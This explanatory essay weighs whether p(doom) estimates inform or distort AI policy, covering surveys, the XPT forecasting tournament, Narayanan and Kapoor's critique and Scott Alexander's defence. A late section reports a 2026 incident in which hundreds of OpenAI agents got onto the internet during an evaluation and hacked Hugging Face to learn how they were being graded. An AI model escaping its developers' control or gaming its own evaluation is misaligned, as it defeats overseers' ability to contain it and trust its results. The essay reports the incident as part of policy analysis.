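# Do p(doom) numbers inform or distort AI policy and debate?

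## What p(doom) numbers are and where they come from

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others mean any existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers, executives and commentators give figures from practically zero to above 99%.

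The earliest known user of the term "p(doom)" was a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. In a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI, Tyler wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. Tyler used "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause, and suspected that people with plans to save the world tend to exaggerate the danger. In 2010 Tyler expressed the same suspicion about the organisation now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was raising money to work on AI risks.

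The next use that LessWrong readers have found dates from 6 November 2021. In the chat log *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls a point in his argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning it might explain why their estimates differ. Shah doesn't explain the term and Yudkowsky doesn't ask what it means, so people in the field were probably using it already. The term spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the best-known researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public. By 2024 an Australian rock band had named its record label p(doom) Records.

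### Probabilities for things that happen once

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes something, given what they know. It differs from a frequency, which is the share of repeated trials in which an event happens. A commuter whose bus came late on 30 of the last 100 mornings can state a frequency, but nobody can do this for human extinction, which has never happened. People also have subjective probabilities about ordinary matters, and *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) recommends practising on uncontroversial ones, such as "60% I'll go to the party tonight". Tonight's party happens only once, and the 60% sums up what the speaker knows about their own mood and diary.

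Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question to give a starting rate. To estimate the chance that a friend will finish their first marathon, a forecaster could start with the finishing rate among all starters, among first-timers, or among 50-year-old first-timers who trained for six weeks. The narrower classes resemble the friend more closely but contain fewer runners, and there is no rule for choosing among them.

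Calibration and scoring rules are two ways to judge a forecaster. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 20% if it rains on about a fifth of the days given a 20% chance of rain. Someone who announced the yearly average every morning would also be well calibrated, but wouldn't help people tell which days will be wet. A scoring rule is a formula for grading forecasts once the outcome is known, and it rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones. One example is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

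The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so an 80% forecast scores about 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. The penalty has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can't offset the loss with later forecasts. Under both the logarithmic and Brier rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes q but reports p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

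Grading a forecast requires a known outcome. Forecasts for the year 2100 can't be graded yet, and no one would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction.

### Personal statements

Most of the figures in the news are personal statements made in interviews or social media posts. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported his figure alongside Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction caused by AI and a 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

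These are answers to different questions. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which includes outcomes well short of extinction and has no date attached, so a person could consistently agree with both Amodei and Hubinger. Hinton's range takes other experts' views into account; on independent judgment alone, Hinton has put the figure at over 50%. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, gave 50% as a conditional probability, one that applies only if somebody builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Someone who agreed with Irving and thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of arriving this century would get a 10% risk from superintelligence for the century.

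Even one person may give different figures for different outcomes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction as a result of building it at only about 20%. The press mostly focused on the 50% figure. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk far lower in 2024, at below 0.01%, which he said was less than the risk of an asteroid wiping people out.

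### Surveys

A survey puts the same question to many people, so their answers are at least comparable. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey on the future of the field, and 2,778 took part. In one version of a question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Another version, limited to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%.

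About one in seven of those invited replied, and critics doubted both the sample and the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, said he declined to take part because many of the questions came from an existential-risk perspective. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who didn't respond either, suspected that junior people and people eager to be heard were more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. It's hard to say how far, or even in which direction, answers from those who didn't reply would have moved the 5%.

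A much higher figure comes from Harvard. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a public talk there on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and put common counterarguments. The audience could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a median of 70% afterwards among the 89 people who completed both. (Attendees chose among seven ranges, so 70% is the midpoint of "60–80%".)

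Much of the gap between 5% and 70% is explained by who attended the talk. These people had chosen an evening lecture with that title, and their median estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke. Afterward, a third of the 89 raised their estimate by at least one range, and 7% lowered it. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard an argument for high risk may feel some pressure to report a high number.

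The wording differed too. Kestin and Soares took their question from AI Impacts but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This makes the answer a conditional probability, which can differ greatly from an unconditional one. Suppose someone believes that doom has a 70% chance if companies go ahead unimpeded and a 10% chance if governments step in, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Their unconditional p(doom) is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%. They would therefore answer 70% on the Harvard survey and 40% on the researchers' survey. The two surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI improved a great deal in that time, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the condition alone.

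The format of the answer can affect estimates even more than the wording of the question. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader noted that in the institute's own polling of the public, people who gave extinction risks as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. A staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised them, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts and practised forecasters.

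### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasting tournaments are meant to produce more careful numbers by paying people for accuracy and requiring them to give reasons. The main one on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk, and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on short-term, usually geopolitical, questions. Over four stages, participants worked alone and then in teams, and explained their forecasts in writing. The institute offered prizes for good explanations.

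The organisers couldn't wait to see the outcomes of forecasts for dates after 2030, so they used reciprocal scoring. Rose Hadshar explains in an account written with the institute that participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately scored highest. The hope is that people who do this well are also good at forecasting real events. There is some evidence for this over short periods, but little over long ones.

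The organisers defined the events tightly. Extinction meant that AI kills everyone or reduces the world's population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years because of AI. These were the median answers:

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2030 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
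| AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' 3% is the median answer of only 29 people. They were also an unusual group, since about 42% of all the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts who signed up dropped out. In both groups, participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower figures. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting each other, and they are a small group who talk to each other a lot. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions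 that had resolved by mid-2025.

Superforecasters may have given lower numbers than the AI experts because they expected advanced AI to come later, or not at all. The institute tested this in a survey after the tournament by telling people to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour, or something just as transformative, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Timing therefore explains some of the disagreement, but most of it seems to have other causes. All these forecasts date from before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed.

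Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side of the XPT materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months and financial incentives to persuade each other. At Harvard, a third of the audience raised their estimates after listening to one speaker for an hour. But those were mostly people with no forecast to defend, while the XPT's experts largely arrived with settled views and debated their opponents in written comments. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the details by the time it came.

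### Two uses in policy

The simplest political use of a p(doom) is to signal that a risk deserves attention. The number needn't be exact for this, and 5% and 20% serve the purpose about equally well. Some officials have given their own figures, such as Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who has said about 15%. In September 2026, the week that Hubinger's estimate spread online, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, was calling US senators to a briefing on AI. The phrase Axios quotes from him, "extraordinary dangers", doesn't include a percentage.

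The XPT supports the point about exactness. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the probability of extinction differed about eightfold.

The other use of p(doom) numbers is in cost-benefit reasoning, where their size matters. An expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. In a world of eight billion people, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. A law that cut the risk by a tenth would save 24 million lives in expectation on the experts' median and 3 million on the superforecasters', not counting future generations. Whether the law is worth the delayed medicines or lost growth could depend on which median a government believes.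 There was a hint of this after the XPT, when the institute asked people to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI.

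## The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

A government needs a reliable probability of disaster to weigh laws by expected deaths. In July 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a reliable probability of human extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these particular estimates in policy because they think the estimates have too little support, though they allow that this could change. They do not object to forecasting AI extinction as research, or to companies and other private decision makers using the results. They also do not reject subjective probabilities in principle. In the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host accused Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian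 epistemology, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends giving probabilities to one-off events.

### What a government owes the public

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, AI systems that a developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Many people and companies benefit from these models, so a government that took them away would have to explain why. If its reason is a forecast, the forecaster has to explain that forecast. Forecasts that the public can ignore, such as the odds for a horse race, don't need an explanation.

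Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability can't justify a policy without evidence behind it. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, people would ask for the evidence. They suspect people ask less often about AI because most probabilities in daily life come from some sound method, so a number seems better founded than a worry expressed in words.

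### Past cases, theory and judgment

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, by working from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. Car insurers use past cases, and their estimate of a driver's risk might shift by 20% depending on which earlier drivers they compare, which is accurate enough for setting a premium. Political events are harder to forecast. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations or other forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

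Alexander, who takes AI risk much more seriously than they do, had made a similar complaint in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Alexander uses the term "reference class tennis" for exchanges in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Someone still has to argue that one comparison is better than another, which he thinks is just as hard as arguing about AI directly.

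Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has observed. They then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power human-level AI would need. Several researchers have based such estimates on guesses about the number of computations in a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

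The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, and the forecasters' judgments differ widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor put the difference at a factor of 100 or more by comparing the high end of one group with the low end of the other. The two medians differ only about eightfold. But the AI experts also disagree widely among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times their lower quartile of 0.25%.

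The forecasters' written reasons didn't reassure Narayanan and Kapoor either. Some participants imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they think anyone could do it equally well. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given figures of his own, has also said that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

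### Whether a track record could help

A good track record is sometimes reason to trust a person's judgment even when they can't explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't justify trusting forecasts of AI extinction. They wouldn't trust a forecaster about aliens because of an excellent record on elections, since the two subjects have so little in common, and they think AI extinction is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on. They add that greatly exaggerating tail risks (the risks of very unlikely events) barely changes a forecaster's score under a scoring rule.

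They support the second claim with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F reports them exactly, but G never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. By their calculation, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

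To see why, let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is on the order of ε² with the logarithmic score and ε³ with the Brier score, or 0.0001 and 0.000001. Individual scores vary much more than this by chance. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a typical error of √(0.1/N). For this error to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score or 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score.

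These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, so G may win by drawing easier ones. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical forecasts for every event with a true probability of at least 1%. With the logarithmic score, the difference between their scores then has a mean and a variance of about ε²/4. The number of questions needed is therefore 1.645² ÷ (ε²/4), or roughly 110,000, where 1.645 is the usual multiplier for one-sided 95% confidence. With the Brier score, it's roughly 80,000. Only about one in a hundred of these questions concerns a rare event, so a tester who asked only about rare events would need around a thousand.

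Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true chances were one in a million, it would be almost certain. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimates of tail risks "simply empirically undetectable". This doesn't affect their point about elections and aliens, because a forecaster who did well on 300 questions about dam failures and volcanic eruptions would have shown skill at estimating small probabilities, but not at forecasting AI.

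### Reasons to suspect inflated estimates

If nobody can check the estimates, a shared bias could go unnoticed, and averaging many forecasts wouldn't remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bias is probably upward. They argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier to believe it could end badly. Among people who work on AI safety, they add, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. They also say that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with the effective altruism community, which worries about AI. In the XPT, this overlap was much greater among the subject experts than among the superforecasters.

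The scoring rules could also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is unlimited for forecasting 0% if the event happens, but tiny for forecasting 1% if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters with only a vague range in mind should report the higher end. For example, a forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10% would get the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 3.4%, rather than the middle value of 0.1%.

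This is a weaker reason for suspicion than the others. If the forecaster is right about the three possibilities, the event has a 3.4% chance given what they know, and a government calculating expected deaths should use that number. The scoring rule has only made the forecaster give the 10% its proper weight. It also had little direct effect on the XPT's forecasts for 2100, because participants earned their scores on those by predicting each other's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that, now that the tournament's medians are public, participants in a future tournament scored this way could do well by staying close to them, and the forecasts might converge without any new evidence.

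Other influences, such as the salaries of people who build AI, may push estimates too low. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that underestimates are possible, but say they find the reasons for them less persuasive and leave those reasons out.

### What happens when the numbers reach a government

While at the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan described her views on AI as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. They say few people are trained to handle very small or very large numbers, and most sort them into rough categories such as "insignificant". Experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. If the aim is only to signal concern, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer plain words,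 such as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They strongly disagree with the statement but admire its bluntness.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about officials who take the numbers literally. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction, which makes the loss so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists.

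The number of expected deaths is large even without counting future generations. For a population of 8 billion, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. A government could justify halting AI development much more easily with the first figure than with the second. If it gave each estimate equal weight because it didn't know which to believe, it would get about 0.5%, or 40 million deaths. Nearly all of that comes from the higher estimate, which is why inflated estimates matter so much in this kind of calculation. But a 1% risk to people now alive isn't Pascalian, since governments routinely act on much smaller risks. The objection here has to be that the 1% is unfounded, which the rest of the essay tries to show.

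Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, makes the same kind of calculation. If mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he reasons, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Gowers, a mathematician, joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety without being sure how worried to be. Nobody has measured the 0.1% either, but the calculation supports a decision by volunteers about their own time, which is the kind of private use that Narayanan and Kapoor accept.

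Gowers' calculation also uses the change in risk, which is what policymakers need to know. A p(doom) doesn't provide this, as Malcolm Sharpe pointed out in a comment on the 2024 essay. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid if people do nothing, then estimate how much a plan to deflect it would help. Sharpe sees no such baseline for AI, because companies try to keep their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Forecasters could still estimate the probability of doom with and without a particular law, and the difference would be the number a legislator wants, but it would rest on the same sort of judgment as the original estimate.

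Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role in policy for forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or effects on employment, because the outcomes become known and forecasters can build a relevant track record. Choosing a milestone that matters is difficult. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought such performance had little bearing on policy.

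### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor end the essay by advising governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They advise against restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk".

Aryeh Englander objected in the comments on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would increase the risk. Englander was happy to favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

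The strongest objection to the essay is that "likely to increase x-risk" is itself a judgment about the probability of extinction, with no better reference class than anyone's estimate of 10%. Ignorance also isn't a reason to choose a low number. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) comments on a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe. Grossi argues that someone with no idea how the layers will perform should assign doom a higher probability than one might first expect.

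Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in the footnote about underestimates, that advocates must defend their high estimates because they use them to justify policies that restrict freedom. Someone who used a low estimate to justify a restriction would have to defend it too.

The answer assumes that leaving AI companies unrestricted is the neutral starting point. People who believe the companies are exposing everyone else to a risk of death would put the burden of proof on the companies, as governments already do with makers of new medicines. The answer also assumes there's time to wait for the advocates to find better evidence, although Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their opening paragraph that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. Even if both assumptions are right, the burden of proof only gives governments a reason not to restrict AI yet. Narayanan and Kapoor would need evidence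 of their own to show that restrictions would make extinction more likely.

### What they have written since

In April 2025 they published a much longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They still say that AI risk probabilities lack foundations, but they now say that the effects of a policy are also uncertain, "not just in magnitude but also in direction". They write that keeping powerful AI in few hands "might" make catastrophes worse. This is more cautious than the earlier "likely" and moves some way towards Englander's position.

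Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may really be zero and research could find out whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course or not, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor count a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend, as a speculative risk, but not nuclear war. A speculative risk can still deserve a response, and the 2% estimate was useful while astronomers collected more data. So they want governments to fund research on AI risks and to monitor how people use AI and how it fails.

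They recommend robustness instead of cost-benefit calculations. A robust policy helps, or at least does no harm, even if the assumptions behind it prove wrong. Most of their proposals pass this test, including early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. The exceptions are their proposals to cautiously promote competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government that adopts these proposals is betting that such an AI is unlikely or far off, even if it never states a probability.

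*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted. It asks for a stronger justification when a government acts against harms that haven't yet happened, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, or bypasses the normal legislative process. By this standard, it considers export controls on chips a modest measure but holds that licences for AI models would need a much stronger justification.

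Kapoor and Narayanan revised their views further that September, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They think they were right that dangerous behaviour would appear while AI agents were still far from able to do serious harm. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

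A set of particular failures changed the pair's minds, and no p(doom) was involved. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) noted that they didn't respond directly to Evan Hubinger's estimate from the week before. But overconfidence in companies' precautions is one reason someone might underestimate the risk, and in 2024 the pair had declared such reasons out of scope. The incidents also give forecasters some real cases of lost control to work with, though nobody knows how the frequency of small AI incidents relates to that of large ones, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts.

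### Whether current laws depend on a p(doom)

A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only safety laws they find overly aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53, the law Newsom signed a year later, contains no probability of extinction. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, with thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, to identify the models that need the most scrutiny.

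Some legislators may have had a p(doom) in mind when they voted on SB 53, but they didn't need to agree on one. The bill mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended these kinds of measures that April, saying they would help however AI develops. A legislator who puts the risk at 0.01% and one who puts it at 10% could both vote for such measures.

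## The argument for stating a probability, and how forecasters' records bear on it

In spring 2024, a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Scott Alexander defended giving probabilities to events that happen only once. His essay, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, appeared on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was arguing with people who accept a probability only as a frequency, and who think a 45% chance of landing on Mars before 2050 must be made up. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the essay and largely agree with it, since their own objection is empirical and concerns only public policy. Both essays could therefore be right, and the question here is how much of Alexander's defence still holds when a government uses a p(doom).

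### Percentages and words

Alexander first argues that probabilities are clearer than words. Nobody objects when an engineer says that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. But they are also unlikely to reach Pluto by then, and even less likely to reach the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. To express these differences in words, a speaker needs phrases such as "very unlikely" and "extraordinarily unlikely", and listeners have to guess what each one means. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" could describe either.

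Such guesses can go badly wrong. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, where they also tested how much information people lose by avoiding numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people about world politics between 2011 and 2015 and rounded each to the midpoint of a bin. They used either two bins, to represent phrases like "we judge", three, for low, moderate and high confidence, or seven, for the terms that US intelligence agencies use, from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the median increase in the Brier score, which measures error, across 380 questions.

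| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bins, narrow at both ends (official US scale) | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 7 equal bins | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 equal bins | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 equal bins | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Alexander makes the stronger claim that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%. These results don't show that. Seven equal bins turn 15%, 20%, 23% and 28% all into 21%, so the loss of accuracy could come from treating 15% and 28% as the same, even if a difference of three points doesn't matter. Much of the loss also seems to come from the ends of the scale, since superforecasters lost far less with the official bins, which are narrower there. For an event that doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0001, and rounding it to 7% makes the score about fifty times worse.

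Many p(doom) figures lie at the ends of the probability scale. Rounding to the midpoints of seven equal bins would turn both of the XPT's medians for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, into 7%. But the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied looked ahead 76 days on average. They are good evidence for using numbers in an intelligence report, but weak evidence on whether anyone can tell 0.38% from 3% over most of a century.

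### Knowing a lot and knowing nothing

Critics often complain that a precise figure suggests knowledge the speaker doesn't have. Alexander answers that a probability expresses how likely an outcome is, not how much evidence supports the estimate, which people can ask about separately. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way, and for an unknown process whose results a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying which is which. A plain "no" also leaves out the amount of evidence. Alexander would say "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, though dozens of good studies support the first answer and nobody has studied the second question.

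Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani argue against Alexander's essay in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast Increments. They call it insane for 50% to mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". They say his interpretation of probability cripples people's ability to communicate, which was his complaint about banning numbers.

The coins illustrate the worry that a probability alone doesn't show how much new evidence could change it. Two people might both start by giving heads a 50% chance. After ten heads in a row, the one who knows the coin is fair should still say 50%, while the one who began by thinking every degree of bias equally likely should now say 92%. The second person therefore had much more reason to wait for more tosses. A government that hears "10%" would likewise want to know whether another year of research could move the figure to 1% or 40%, because that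 affects whether to act now. Alexander is right that the government can ask, but a figure quoted in a headline often comes without the answer.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd are showing that they do know something. They know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than, in his example, a new way of cracking walnuts. They weigh these facts and reach an estimate, and he thinks a number is the best way to express even a lightly held opinion.

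The weak step is starting from 50%. In the example of the unknown process, the stranger's labels are arbitrary, so neither is favoured however the process works, but "AI destroys humanity" isn't an arbitrary label. Someone equally ignorant could divide the future into extinction, lesser disasters and no disaster, and give each a third. Alexander doesn't need the 50%, since everyone knows something about AI, but without it he has no agreed starting point for weighing what is known.

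### Numbers that behave like chances

Alexander's best argument is that good forecasts are useful. Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, might give a client a 17% chance that the president will be impeached. Events the team puts at 17% happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and the figure rises when impeachment becomes more likely. An oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the probability of impeachment, but offers "shmrobability" to anyone who objects to the word. He then gives his own estimate of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

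The 20% has few of the properties that made the 17% useful. Good forecasters haven't converged on it, and nobody can check it against a run of similar cases. Even a perfect record doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable on a particular subject, a problem Chugg and Masrani discuss as the difference between marginal and conditional guarantees. A marginal guarantee holds on average over all cases, while a conditional one holds for a particular kind of case. Suppose a forecaster gives a 17% chance to one outcome in each of 50 elections and 50 wars, and that outcome occurs in 30% of the elections and 4% of the wars. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, because 17 of the 100 outcomes occurred, but the forecasts were too low for elections and too high for wars.

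Alexander also denies that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He says a probability is the result of reasoning, whether the reasoning took two seconds or hundreds of hours. He considers "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" the same type of statement as "climatologists believe global warming is real". A listener learns that a knowledgeable person has found some arguments convincing, and can read Bengio's papers for the arguments themselves. This is a fair account of what the sentence means, but citing climatologists is stronger evidence than citing one AI researcher. Climatologists broadly agree and can compare their models with measured temperatures, while AI researchers' figures range from nearly 0% to over 99%.

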